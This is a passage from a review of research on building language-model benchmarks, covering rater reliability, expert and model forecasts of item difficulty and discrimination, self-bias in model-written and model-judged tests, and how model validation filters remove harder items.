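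A negative alpha means that the raters disagreed more than they would have by chance. With two raters, alpha can be near −1 if, for example, one gives almost every item a 5 and the other gives almost every item a 4. It can also be near −1 if one rater reads the scale backwards, which is easy to do with a scale for "ambiguity". *BenchBench* attributes the low values to ceiling effects and differences in how the raters used the scales, and it does not base its quantitative conclusions on these ratings. Ceiling effects alone would put alpha near zero, so the raters must also have used the ambiguity scale differently.

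Agreement among experts was little better in other studies. Linde and colleagues found almost no agreement among the four experts who rated their medical imaging questions, and the experts for the language processing test agreed 54% of the time. *Savaal* (2025), a paper on generating questions from documents, compared the judgements of experts who had rated questions about the same document. Their judgements of the quality of the answer options correlated at 0.10 for one way of generating questions and −0.18 for another. For depth of understanding, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.76. Experts may therefore agree more about some qualities than others, and depth is probably closer to difficulty than option quality is. The samples were small, and the researchers expect stronger correlations with more ratings.

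Disagreement weakens any correlation between ratings and results. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between items and not noise. The *attenuation formula* gives the effect of imperfect reliability:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of difficulty)

Suppose that the true correlation between quality and difficulty is 0.5, the reliability of the ratings is 0.3 and the reliability of the difficulty estimates is 0.8. The observed correlation is then

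0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.24

A researcher who squares this figure would conclude that quality accounts for 6% of the variation in difficulty, when the true share is 25%.

Averaging marks from more raters would reduce the noise. If one rater's marks have a reliability of 0.3, the average of five such raters has a reliability of about 0.68, and the observed correlation rises to 0.37. But if the true correlation is zero, adding raters won't change it.

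Alpha also differs slightly from the reliability that the formula requires, because it falls when one rater is always a point stricter than another, even if both rank the items in the same order. The *BenchBench* figures may therefore make the ratings look less useful than they are.

### Validity and discrimination across six writers

None of this makes validity unimportant. The *BenchBench* results contain some evidence that it helps discrimination:

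| Model that wrote the items | Items removed by the checks | Mean discrimination | Mean accuracy | Fatal flaws in the human audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 82.6% | 0 of 25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 84.0% | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 81.2% | 0 of 25 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 85.7% | 0 of 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 83.6% | 1 of 24 |
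| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 80.8% | 2 of 25 |

Models that had more items removed by the checks tended to write items with lower discrimination (a correlation of about −0.62). The discrimination figures cover only items that passed the checks, so the removed items did not lower them directly. A plausible explanation is that models whose items fail the checks more often also produce more faults that the checks miss.

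However, the correlation is based on six writers, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.95 to +0.39. Without GPT-5 mini, the correlation shrinks to −0.15. The paper also reports separate correlations for three of the nine variants: −0.56 for computer science in Chinese, −0.54 for medical questions with images, and 0.04 for computer science in English, which had eight writers. All of these figures compare writers, so they do not show whether any one writer's higher-rated items discriminate more.

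The accuracy figures in *BenchBench* do not support its conclusion that many tests look hard because their items are ambiguous or invalid. Across the six writers, the correlation between the share of removed items and mean accuracy is only 0.06. If faults made some tests look hard, accuracy should have been lower on tests by the writers with the most removed items, unless the checks had already caught the faults responsible.

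Between 7% and 12% of each writer's items had negative discrimination, well above the share the auditors judged fatally flawed. With only ten models, chance would produce some negative values, so these items are not necessarily faulty. But the auditors' approval did not guarantee that stronger models would do better on an item.

### Flawed items that are harder for models

Balepur and colleagues used language models to check individual items from 12 existing multiple-choice benchmarks against the 19 rules, with up to 1,000 items from each. They first compared the models' judgements with people's. Ten models then answered the items, with 75% accuracy on those with at least two writing errors and 83% on the others. The difference was in the same direction in eleven of the benchmarks. The twelfth, HellaSwag, allowed no comparison because every item had at least two errors.

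Badly written items therefore tend to be harder for models, so removing them would make a benchmark more valid but also easier. But the relationship is weak for single items. About 83% of the items had two or more writing errors. If facility has a standard deviation of 0.25, as in the earlier example, the gap of 8 percentage points between those items and the rest corresponds to a correlation of only 0.12.

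Balepur and colleagues also looked for shortcuts, which are clues in the options that let a model find the answer without reading the question. Items with shortcuts were not consistently easier for models, and on some benchmarks the models did worse on them.

The figures in *BenchMarker* show that items with shortcuts or writing errors discriminate slightly less than other items, although its appendix states that they discriminate better. The mean discrimination parameter (a) was 1.27 for items with at least two writing errors and 1.33 for the others. It was 1.25 for items with shortcuts and 1.28 for items without. Schmucker and Moore's results point in the same direction.

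Writing errors can also affect rankings. When Balepur and colleagues removed all items with two or more errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. In random samples of the same size, each of these models moved by one place, so the errors probably explain only part of the change. The top models' scores were also close together.

MMLU-Pro, whose additional wrong options were written by a language model, is harder than MMLU partly because more of its items are faulty. The ten models averaged 79% accuracy on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. According to the automatic judges, the share of items with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%, and the share with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%. Some increase is expected, because each additional option is another chance for a mistake. One item asks how an element's atomic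 number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer marked correct is "zero", but "does not change" is listed as a wrong option. The two answers mean the same thing, so a model can solve the problem correctly and still be marked wrong.

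## Can experts or models tell in advance which items will be hard?

Quality ratings are weak evidence of difficulty, partly because most rubrics don't include it. One remedy is to ask raters directly how hard each item is. Testing organisations tried this long before language models existed, because good forecasts would save them the cost of trying out new items on students. Researchers now ask language models for the same forecasts. Both people and models usually do better than chance, but their estimates of difficulty are rarely accurate enough to replace test results, and their estimates of discrimination are even less accurate.

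### Seven training sessions for four test developers

*Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics* (Bejar, 1983) studied four developers of an American multiple-choice test of written English, who had 3 to 20 years of experience with such tests. In three training sessions of three hours each, they estimated an item's difficulty and discrimination, discussed the item, estimated again, and then saw the real figures from about 2,000 students. For both types of item on the test, their combined estimates always correlated below 0.50 with the real figures.

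Four more sessions followed, each on particular kinds of grammatical error, and then a final trial with 100 items. Bejar concluded that the developers' ratings were still well short of a correlation of about 0.80, the level at which they could replace a trial with students. The developers also could not explain why some items were harder than others that tested the same error.

In the final trial, the reliability of the developers' difficulty ratings was 0.95 for one set of 50 items and 0.91 for the other, so disagreement between them does not explain their poor estimates. They had discussed each item before rating it and had a table of average difficulties for each kind of error, which probably brought their estimates closer together. Bejar suggests that adding raters could in principle make the estimates good enough, but by the attenuation formula the gain would be small. With a reliability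 of 0.95, even an unlimited number of similar raters would raise a correlation of 0.50 only to 0.50 / √0.95 ≈ 0.51. Raters who worked independently would agree less, so averaging their estimates would help more.

Teachers might do better because they know the people who will take the test. Many exam boards rely on such knowledge to set pass marks by the Angoff method. As *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* explains, experts imagine candidates who are just good enough to pass and estimate how well this group would do on each item. The sum of the estimates, averaged across the experts, becomes the pass mark. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how well their borderline students, and all their students together, would do on each item of a 50-item science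 test that 724 of the students took. The estimates were more accurate for all the students than for the borderline group, but not very accurate for either.

### One student's worth of evidence

Ranking items by difficulty may be easier than estimating percentages. *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?* (Benton, 2020) used judgements from experts who compared two mathematics questions at a time and chose the harder one. The questions came from six papers for the GCSE, an exam English pupils usually take at 16. More than 5,000 candidates had taken each paper. The correlation between judged difficulty and facility ranged from 0.26 to 0.57 in absolute value.

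For comparison, Benton picked single candidates at random and correlated their marks on each question with how well all candidates did on it. In most of the exam papers, one candidate's marks were about as informative about question difficulty as the experts' combined judgements, and five candidates' marks were almost always more informative.

A correlation of 0.5 also leaves a lot of error in the prediction for any one item. If s is the standard deviation of facility and r is the correlation, the typical error of a prediction is roughly

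s × √(1 − r²)

Facilities in these papers had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, so a forecaster who used no judges and assigned every question the average facility would typically be wrong by about 22 points. Using judges whose predictions correlate with actual facility at r = 0.5 would reduce that error only to about 19 points.

Correlations from different studies are hard to compare because they rise when the items vary more in difficulty. If some single-digit sums were added to an exam, any judge would recognise them as easy, and the correlation would rise even if the judge was no better at ordering the other questions. Benton reanalysed several earlier studies with correlations from 0.18 to 0.84. The study with a correlation of 0.18 had a typical error of 16.9 points, which was smaller than the 18.9 points in a study with a correlation of 0.79.

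The best of these results, a correlation of 0.84 and an error of 13.7 points, came from arithmetic questions for high school admission. Bejar suggests that mathematics is easier to judge because the operation an item requires largely determines its difficulty, whereas many things can make a writing item hard.

Benton found that experts' errors in judging single items only partly cancel out over a whole test. He split one GCSE paper at random into two halves 100 times, and in 28 of the splits the half that the experts had judged harder was easier for the candidates. A benchmark builder who compares the difficulty of a human-written and a model-written set by eye has much the same task, although large differences should be easier to see than the modest ones that random splits produce.

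Judges do much better when they compare items that differ a lot in difficulty. If judged and real difficulty correlate at 0.5, a judge should put two randomly chosen items in the right order about two thirds of the time. In *QG-SMS* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025), three computer science students with teaching experience compared pairs of questions on lectures about artificial intelligence. The researchers had chosen pairs whose facility (the proportion of test-takers who answer correctly) differed by at least 0.15. The students' majority verdict picked the easier question in about 90% of the pairs, which corresponds to 19 out of 21.

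All these judges predicted students' results, so their record does not show how well experts would predict which items language models fail. A benchmark builder rarely has to guess, though, because the builder can run the models on the draft items.

### Newer models call hard items easy

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, used 1,443 multiple-choice items from a large American college admissions test of reading and writing. Each item had a known difficulty level: easy, medium or hard. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.4 labelled 217 of the items as follows (the counts follow from the published percentages):

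| Known level | GPT-4.1: easy | GPT-4.1: medium | GPT-4.1: hard | GPT-5.4: easy | GPT-5.4: medium | GPT-5.4: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (77 items) | 42 | 34 | 1 | 74 | 3 | 0 |
| Medium (75 items) | 5 | 64 | 6 | 69 | 4 | 2 |
| Hard (65 items) | 3 | 34 | 28 | 37 | 25 | 3 |

Wang and colleagues measure agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which penalises large mistakes more than small ones:

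κ = 1 − (observed penalty) / (penalty expected by chance)

With three levels, the penalty is 0.25 for a label one level off and 1 for a label two levels off. The chance penalty is the total penalty expected if the model used each label as often as it did but assigned the labels at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. GPT-4.1 was one level off on 79 items and two levels off on 4, so its penalty was 79 × 0.25 + 4 = 23.75. The chance penalty is 56.3, which gives κ = 1 − 23.75 / 56.3 ≈ 0.578.

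GPT-4.1 had the best result of the large language models, a kappa of 0.578, when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, was set to zero. At the default temperature, its kappa was 0.447. ConvBERT, a small language model that the researchers had trained on about a thousand labelled items from the same test, did better, with a kappa of 0.625.

GPT-5.4's kappa was only 0.197. It labelled 37 of the 65 hard items as easy and only three as hard, while GPT-5 labelled none of them as hard. GPT-5's kappa fell from 0.41 with minimal reasoning effort to about 0.2 with medium or high effort.

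The newer models were not nearly as bad at ranking the items by difficulty. *Rank correlation*, which compares two orderings and ignores the scale, was 0.50 for GPT-4.1 at the default temperature, 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.40 for GPT-5.4. Much of the drop in kappa therefore comes from where the newer models set the cutoff between easy and hard. Wang and colleagues suspect a "curse of knowledge", in which a capable model underestimates how hard students find things it can do easily. When they told the models to take the role of a weak student in a separate test, GPT-5's kappa rose from 0.136 to 0.433. GPT-4.1 recognised more of the hard items but fewer of the easy ones, and its rank correlation hardly changed.

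A second test, on Brazil's national secondary school exam, the ENEM, gave similar results. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) had ten models rate 1,031 items from 1 to 10 and compared the ratings with the official IRT difficulties on the same scale. On average, every model underestimated the difficulty, by about 3 points for OpenAI's o3, 1.8 for GPT-4o and around 1 for most of the others. Adding a constant to a model's ratings would remove this bias but would not change their order. The best rank correlation was 0.37, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

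A model can also have a small error while ranking items poorly. Llama 3.2 3B had the smallest typical error of the ten models, at 1.40 points, but its rank correlation was only 0.10. Its ratings clustered around the middle of the scale. Giving every item the average difficulty would have reduced the error to 1.19 points without distinguishing between items. The models may also have been at a disadvantage because Brant and colleagues translated the items into English and replaced diagrams with written descriptions. More than a third of the items contained visual material, and errors were larger on these.

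### Simulated classrooms

A model can also take the test in the role of many different students, and researchers can calculate difficulty from its answers. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this with 631 multiple-choice mathematics items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American testing programme that publishes the share of students who answered each item correctly.

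They first asked ten open-weight models to estimate these shares directly. The correlations with the real shares were all between −0.14 and 0.14, and GPT-4o did barely better. They then prompted each model to answer every item as a student in grade 4, 8 or 12 at one of four skill levels. A simulated class of 300 had 75 students at the lowest level and 105, 75 and 45 at the next three. An item's simulated facility was the share of the class that answered it correctly.

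This worked much better. The average of three models from Google's Gemma family correlated with the real facilities at 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. These correlations are slightly inflated because the researchers combined the models that had done best, but averaging all ten models still gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.74. The items and their statistics are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Acquaye and colleagues reply that memorised statistics should have improved the direct estimates too.

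They also fitted the Rasch model to the simulated answers. Fitting estimates the ability of each skill level and the difficulty of each item by finding the values that make the pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. For the Gemma models, the estimated difficulties would put a randomly chosen easy item and a randomly chosen hard one in the right order 77% to 90% of the time. However, when all the simulated students answer all the items, the Rasch model ranks items exactly by their share of correct answers, so the accuracy of the ranking depends entirely on the simulated answers.

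Models that were better at mathematics were often worse at simulating students. Qwen2.5 32B answered 93% of the items correctly when it played no role, but its simulated facilities correlated with the real ones at only 0.51 to 0.62. The smaller of the two Gemma 2 models answered 72% correctly, and its correlations were 0.61 to 0.74. If a model answers an item correctly in every role, the simulation cannot show that real students find it hard. Mathematical ability is not the only factor, though, since a small Llama model that answered 81% correctly simulated students less accurately than both.

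The simulated students also made different mistakes from real students. Their most common wrong answer matched the real students' on only 31% to 47% of items. Random guessing among the wrong options would match on 25% to 33%, depending on the number of options. A simulation can therefore predict how many students will miss an item without showing why they miss it.

In *QG-SMS*, GPT-4o uses simulated students to judge which of two questions is easier. It reads the lecture, invents at least ten students with different levels of understanding and predicts which of them will answer each question correctly. Nguyen and colleagues found that it was right 69% of the time on questions from two courses, about the same as the best method without simulated students. But the simulation made its judgments more consistent. GPT-4o chose the easier question whichever question came first for about 65% of pairs,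 compared with 55% and 60% for the best alternatives on the two courses.

Simulated groups may also lack the weakest people. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, compared 6,245 Korean adults with 1,300 model-generated personas matched to them by age, sex, education and region. Each rated how well they could do 14 tasks on a computer or a phone. On the computer items, 14% of the adults chose the lowest rating every time, but none of the personas did. Song and Hong point out that a developer who trusted the personas would have added only harder computer items, although the real population needed easier ones as well. The respondents rated their own skills, so the gap may differ on a test with right and wrong answers.

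### Discrimination is harder to predict

Predicting an item's discrimination is harder than predicting its facility, because a judge has to estimate which people will miss the item as well as how many. The discrimination index D is the facility among strong students minus the facility among weak students. If a judge's estimates of these two facilities are each typically off by 20 percentage points and the errors are independent, the estimate of D is typically off by about 28 points. The two errors will often go in the same direction and partly cancel, but the remaining error can still be large compared with D, which is usually no more than 20 to 40 points.

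The three judges in Nguyen and colleagues' study, who were very good at picking the easier question, picked the more discriminating one in 8 of 15 pairs (53%). Fifteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows no sign of skill. The judges said the task was difficult without knowing the students in the class.

In one pair of questions from the study, the first asked about applications of computer vision and the second asked for a specific statistic from the lecture. A group of model-generated experts chose the first as more discriminating because it required students to apply a concept instead of recalling a fact. The real results showed that the second was more discriminating. In the simulation, even the beginners knew some applications of computer vision, while only attentive students remembered the statistic.

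Chen and colleagues ran a larger test on the Cambridge reading items. They had 42 models predict each item's discrimination under four prompts, which gave 168 sets of predictions. They compared items only within the same level of English, so that differences between levels could not raise the correlations. The median rank correlation with the real values was 0.01. The best was 0.17, but this was the highest of 168 results. Showing the models some items with their real values brought their predictions into the usual range but did not improve the ranking within levels.

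The researchers then had the models answer the items and calculated discrimination from the results, treating each combination of model and prompt as a test-taker. The rank correlation rose to 0.23. This is too low for measuring discrimination, but the calculated values may help people decide which items to check first. The fifth of the items with the lowest calculated values contained 38% of the items whose actual discrimination was in the lowest fifth, compared with the 20% expected from a random selection.

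Almost all of this signal came from differences between the models. Some prompts told a model to answer as a student of low, medium or high proficiency, but average accuracy was only about half a percentage point higher in the high role than in the low role. Accuracy rose from low to medium to high in only 8 of the 42 models. The four sets of answers from a single model had no useful correlation with real discrimination (−0.01 on average), while the answers from all 42 models without any role had a correlation of 0.21.

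The prompts for these roles were very brief, whereas Acquaye and colleagues described each skill level in more detail. The two studies also used different subjects, so comparing them does not show exactly how much harder discrimination is to predict than difficulty.

### What the text of an item leaves out

Part of an item's difficulty is visible in its text. Otherwise, experts could not have ranked arithmetic questions so well, and ConvBERT could not have learned anything from labelled examples. The rest depends on what the test-takers know and which mistakes they tend to make. Take this item:

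> What is 1/2 + 1/3? (a) 5/6 (b) 2/5 (c) 1/6 (d) 2/3

The correct answer is 5/6. Pupils who add the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately get 2/5. Suppose that everyone who knows the right method answers correctly, and that the others either all make this mistake or all guess at random:

| Pupils who know the method | Facility if the others add tops and bottoms | Facility if the others guess |
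|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The wording, key and options are identical in all four cases, but the facility ranges from 0.10 to 0.70. A reader can see that 2/5 might be tempting but cannot tell from the item how many pupils have learned the method or would make the mistake. A teacher knows some of this about a particular class, which is why the same teacher may misjudge the item for another class.

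## How does a language model make a test easier when it writes or checks the items?

An item's difficulty depends on who takes the test. A language model that helps build a benchmark is similar to the models that will take it, because they learned from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers to the same benchmark questions. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and accurate models did so more often than weak ones.

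A language model may make a test easier in two ways. When it writes items, it may never produce the ones that similar models would fail. When it checks items, it may reject those as faulty because it fails them too. Models could then score higher than on a test that people had written and checked, even if every remaining item is valid.

### How much does a model gain on its own test?

*Self-bias* is the advantage a model has on a test that it wrote itself. A high score on its own test is not enough to show self-bias, since the test may be easy for everyone. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare the model with a group of reference models:

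relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models on the same test

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test

Suppose a model scores 60% on a human-written test and the reference models also average 60%, giving it a relative score of 1. On a test it wrote itself, it scores 80% and the others average 70%, so its relative score is 1.14 and its self-bias is 0.14. If the others had also averaged 80%, its self-bias would be zero, even though the new test would be 20 points easier for all the models.

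Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding and took each other's tests. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 70% on a test, the model that wrote it gains about 7 extra percentage points in mathematics and 4 in language understanding.

The figures for single models are less reliable than the averages. Some models did relatively badly on almost every model-written test, and Yuan and colleagues attributed this to the models probably having seen the human-written benchmarks in training. A model that has memorised part of a human-written test gets a high relative score on it, and so seems to do worse on the other tests. The averages avoid this problem because the seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores on the human-written test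 average exactly 1.

Dividing by the group's average also doesn't remove every effect of an easy test. Suppose two models score 80% and 40% on a human-written test, and 90% and 70% on an easier one. The weaker model's relative score rises from 0.67 to 0.88. If it wrote the easier test, it appears to have a self-bias of 0.21, but the rise could come from the easier test alone, because weak models usually gain more than strong ones when a test becomes easier.

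### The part played by wrong keys

Yuan and colleagues also estimated where self-bias comes from by letting a model supply only one part of a test at a time. They measured the effect of its wording by having it rephrase human-written questions, and the effect of its keys by having it answer human-written questions and using its answers as the key. To measure the effect of its choice of questions, they had OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for human annotators, rephrase and answer questions that the model had written.

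| What the model supplied | Self-bias in mathematics | Self-bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Only the keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The separate effects add up to more than the total effect, so they must overlap. Wrong answer keys clearly matter most. If a model miscalculates when it writes a key, it will often make the same mistake when it takes the test, and the grader will count its wrong answer as correct. o3-mini marked about 12% of the keys in the generated mathematics tests as wrong.

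Most of this self-bias is therefore a validity problem. Human reviewers who catch wrong answer keys would remove much of it, but the smaller advantages from wording and choice of questions would remain.

Using several generators is another remedy. Yuan and colleagues had models rephrase each other's questions and revise their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. In one set of mathematics tests, these and similar steps reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the tests of several generators reduced it to 0.022, mainly because each model wrote only a fraction of the pooled test. Giving more weight to generators whose results agreed with the pooled test reduced it to 0.014. The full procedure also raised the average correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833 across three subjects and two generation methods.

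Not every model does better on items from its own family. On computer science items in *BenchBench*, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on their own family's items than on others, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower on its own, possibly because it wrote harder items.

### Translation tests in Bemba and Aymara

Unlike a mathematics question, which has a definite answer, a translation needs someone to judge its quality. If the same model writes the test and judges the answers, both steps can bias the results in its favour. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated these two sources of bias, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of several languages, including Bemba, spoken in Zambia, and Aymara, spoken in the Andes. All three then translated the texts into English.

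For each text, the researchers ranked the three translations. Their measure of self-bias is how many places higher a model ranks by its own test or judgement than by those of the other two. To isolate the effect of writing the texts, they had MetricX-QE, a separate automatic metric, score the translations. To isolate the effect of judging, they used human-written texts from a collection called FLORES-200. These are the averages for translation into English:

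| Who wrote the texts | Who judged the translations | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | MetricX-QE | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| People | The model | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| The model | The model | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Writing the texts raised each model's rank by about a tenth to a quarter of a place. Judging the translations had a larger effect. When a model did both, it ranked its own translations first on average, so a benchmark builder who relied on one model would have picked that model as the best translator.

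Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound each other. When a model both wrote and judged, the bias was larger than from writing alone for all three models, but for Gemini and GPT-4.1 it was smaller than from judging alone. This comparison is rough because the texts were different, but it does not suggest that the biases simply add up.

The measure may also exaggerate self-bias. The other two models also rank themselves too high, which pushes the first model down in their rankings and makes its ranking of itself look more inflated than it is.

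### Repetitive texts and texts the writer can translate

One experiment comes close to showing that models avoid writing items they cannot solve. Xu and colleagues compared texts that a model wrote alone with texts for which it also had to supply a reference translation as the answer key. The texts with a reference were easier to translate well. For Gemini's texts in Bemba, the average MetricX error fell from 8.49 to 2.73, while for Claude's it fell only from 4.07 to 3.89. A model that has to provide the answer seems to choose texts it can handle, though the size of this effect varies a great deal.

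Self-bias remained when the models wrote no reference translations, and Xu and colleagues think a uniform style is partly responsible. They compared the character sequences in each text with those in its closest matches. A model's Bemba and Aymara texts were more similar to its own texts on other topics than to other models' texts, even though the prompt asked for varied topics, lengths and styles.

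Some texts were also badly repetitive. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, ends with the same word repeated dozens of times, but Gemini's translation leaves out the repetition and reads like a normal paragraph. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's had this fault, but none of Claude's did. Gemini was slightly better than the other two at repairing its own faulty texts, which gave it a small advantage on its own test.

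To test whether more varied texts would reduce self-bias, the researchers compared the 50 most repetitive and the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts. With MetricX-QE as the judge, self-bias fell from 0.24 places on the repetitive texts to 0.17 on the varied ones for Gemini, and from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1. Claude went from an advantage of 0.21 to a disadvantage of 0.05. By the paper's figures, Claude's improvement was the largest, although the paper describes it as the most modest. When the models also judged the translations, the varied texts reduced self-bias for Gemini and Claude but made almost no difference for GPT-4.1.

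The effect of style depends on how proficient the models are in the language. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias was at most 0.15 places in either direction. The researchers also had the models write and judge open-ended chatbot prompts. Gemini and Claude showed hardly any self-bias with English prompts, while GPT-4.1's self-bias was about 0.2 places in English, Korean and Bemba.

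### Why unrelated models also find the items easier

Self-bias cannot be the main reason model-written items are easier, because in the reading comparison by Gill and colleagues, models from other companies also did better on GPT-4 Turbo's version of DROP.

Wrong answer keys, the largest source of self-bias, would make the test harder for these models, as they do for most models other than the test's writer. If GPT-4 Turbo writes a wrong key, it may repeat the mistake when it takes the test and get credit, but a model that works out the true answer loses a point. Uniform style is not a promising explanation either, because DROP and CondaQA are in English, and the translation study found little sign of it in English.

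Broader similarity between models could explain more. If capable models tend to fail on the same items, and a generator mostly writes items it can solve, then other capable models will usually solve them too. This would barely change the result of the self-bias formula, because the reference models' scores would rise almost as much as the generator's.

But students also did better on the model-written items in most of the exam comparisons, even though they did not learn from the same text as the generators. Some of those items had wrong options that almost nobody chose, or covered only one topic. Both features make items easier for people and models alike, so at least part of the gap does not depend on a special resemblance between the writer and the test-taker.

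A model can also write items that it cannot solve. It can start from the answer, for example by multiplying two primes and asking for the factors, or use a source that the test-taker never sees. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions for the microscopy test in *SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), using images, captions and passages from research papers. When the model took the test, it answered 53% of the questions fully correctly, and 12 of the 16 other models in the results table did better.

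### Throwing out good items

Benchmark builders often have a model check the items, and they delete the ones it rejects. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes an example from JudgeBench, a benchmark for models that judge other models' answers. A language model rechecked the answer key for JudgeBench's knowledge questions, and the builders dropped the items where it disagreed with the key.

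A strict model check can remove many good items. For *RARE* (2026), a benchmark for systems that look up documents, eight researchers reviewed items that two automatic filters had rejected. They found 51 of 120 acceptable for one filter and 59 of 120 for the other. *RARE* defends the strict filters by arguing that losing some good items is better than keeping flawed ones. This is reasonable if the supply of items is large and the lost ones are as hard as the rest. If the lost items are unusually hard, the filter makes the benchmark easier.

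### Minimal pairs and the judges who read them

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) measured how difficult the lost items are. A *minimal pair* is two sentences that differ in one respect, such as a point of grammar, one of which is intended to be better. A language model gets the item right if it assigns that sentence a higher probability than the other.

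The pairs came from existing benchmarks and no language model wrote them for this study, so the study separates the effect of checking from the effect of writing. BLiMP supplied 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people. QFrBLiMP supplied 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12 native speakers. Tang and Qu counted a pair as supported if more than half of its judges chose the intended sentence. They avoid calling the other pairs invalid, because people may disagree about a sentence for reasons such as dialect, but a supported pair is the closest thing to a valid item in this comparison.

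Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each did the validation task in two ways. In the forced-choice version, they saw both sentences and chose the more natural or better written one. In the rating version, they rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and a pair failed unless the intended sentence got the higher rating. This gave six validators, and a majority vote of the three forced-choice validators served as a seventh.

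On BLiMP, the forced-choice validators caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs that most judges did not support, compared with 47% for a single person. They still agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs, about as often as a panel of five people did. Agreement that high is easy to reach because only 5.5% of the pairs lacked support. A validator that approved every pair would agree with the majority about 94.5% of the time and catch none of the unsupported ones.

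All the validators approved a pair in which "James is pleasant to flee from" is the intended sentence and "James is apt to flee from" is the alternative. Only half of the human judges chose the intended sentence.

### The rejected pairs are harder for models

Ten open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters then took both tests. Before scoring the models, Tang and Qu registered Gemini's ratings as their main filter. On supported pairs, the models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower when the filter rejected the pair than when it accepted it (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1). Accuracy was lower on the rejected pairs for all 70 combinations of a test-taker and a validator. About 94% of the weight in the average comes from the Quebec French pairs, because the filter rejected 341 supported pairs there and only 23 in English. The English gap was similar, at 15.7 points, but much less certain.

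One example is a pair of Quebec French sentences, *Les copinages ont occupé la moitié de l'émission!* and the same sentence with the English borrowing *plugs* in place of *copinages*. Of the human judges, 92% chose *copinages*. Six of the seven validators rejected the pair, and only two of the ten models preferred the intended sentence. Deleting this item would have removed a case where people and models clearly disagree.

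Deleting all the pairs rejected by the main filter raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. Part of such a rise can be legitimate, because items with wrong or doubtful keys lower scores unfairly. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), researchers checked and corrected items from Humanity's Last Exam, and the average accuracy of eight models rose by 7 to 10 points. A fairer comparison for the model filter is therefore a human filter that deletes only the unsupported pairs. These are the average accuracies of the ten models:

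| Dataset | No filter | Human filter | Model filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (English) | 78.1% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| QFrBLiMP (Quebec French) | 81.9% | 84.4% | 87.8% |

The human and model filters had the same effect in English. In Quebec French, the model filter raised accuracy by 3.4 points more than the human filter did, partly because it removed many more pairs. It removed 426 pairs, only 85 of which lacked human support, and kept 27 of the 112 that the human filter removed.

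The order of the ten models hardly changed, with at most two of the 45 pairs swapping places under any filter. Filtering would have done little harm to a builder who only wanted to rank models like these, but it would have overstated how close the models are to human judgement.

### Do people reject the same hard pairs?

A rejected pair may simply be hard for everyone. If so, a careless human validator would make the test easier as well, and resemblance between models would have nothing to do with it. Tang and Qu tested this by treating some of the human judges as validators and using the remaining judges to decide which pairs had support:

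| Validator | Supported pairs rejected | How much harder these were for the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 11.4% | 13.7 points |
| Majority of three people | 5.9% | 21.7 points |
| Gemini's ratings | 19.4% | 19.5 points |
| Forced choice by one model | 4.6% to 6.2% | 27.5 to 30.4 points |
| Majority of three models, forced choice | 4.3% | 32.2 points |

Most of the gap also appears when people do the checking. Pairs that one person rejected but the other judges supported were 13.7 points harder for models. The gap was about 6 points larger with Gemini's ratings, but Gemini did no worse than a panel of three people.

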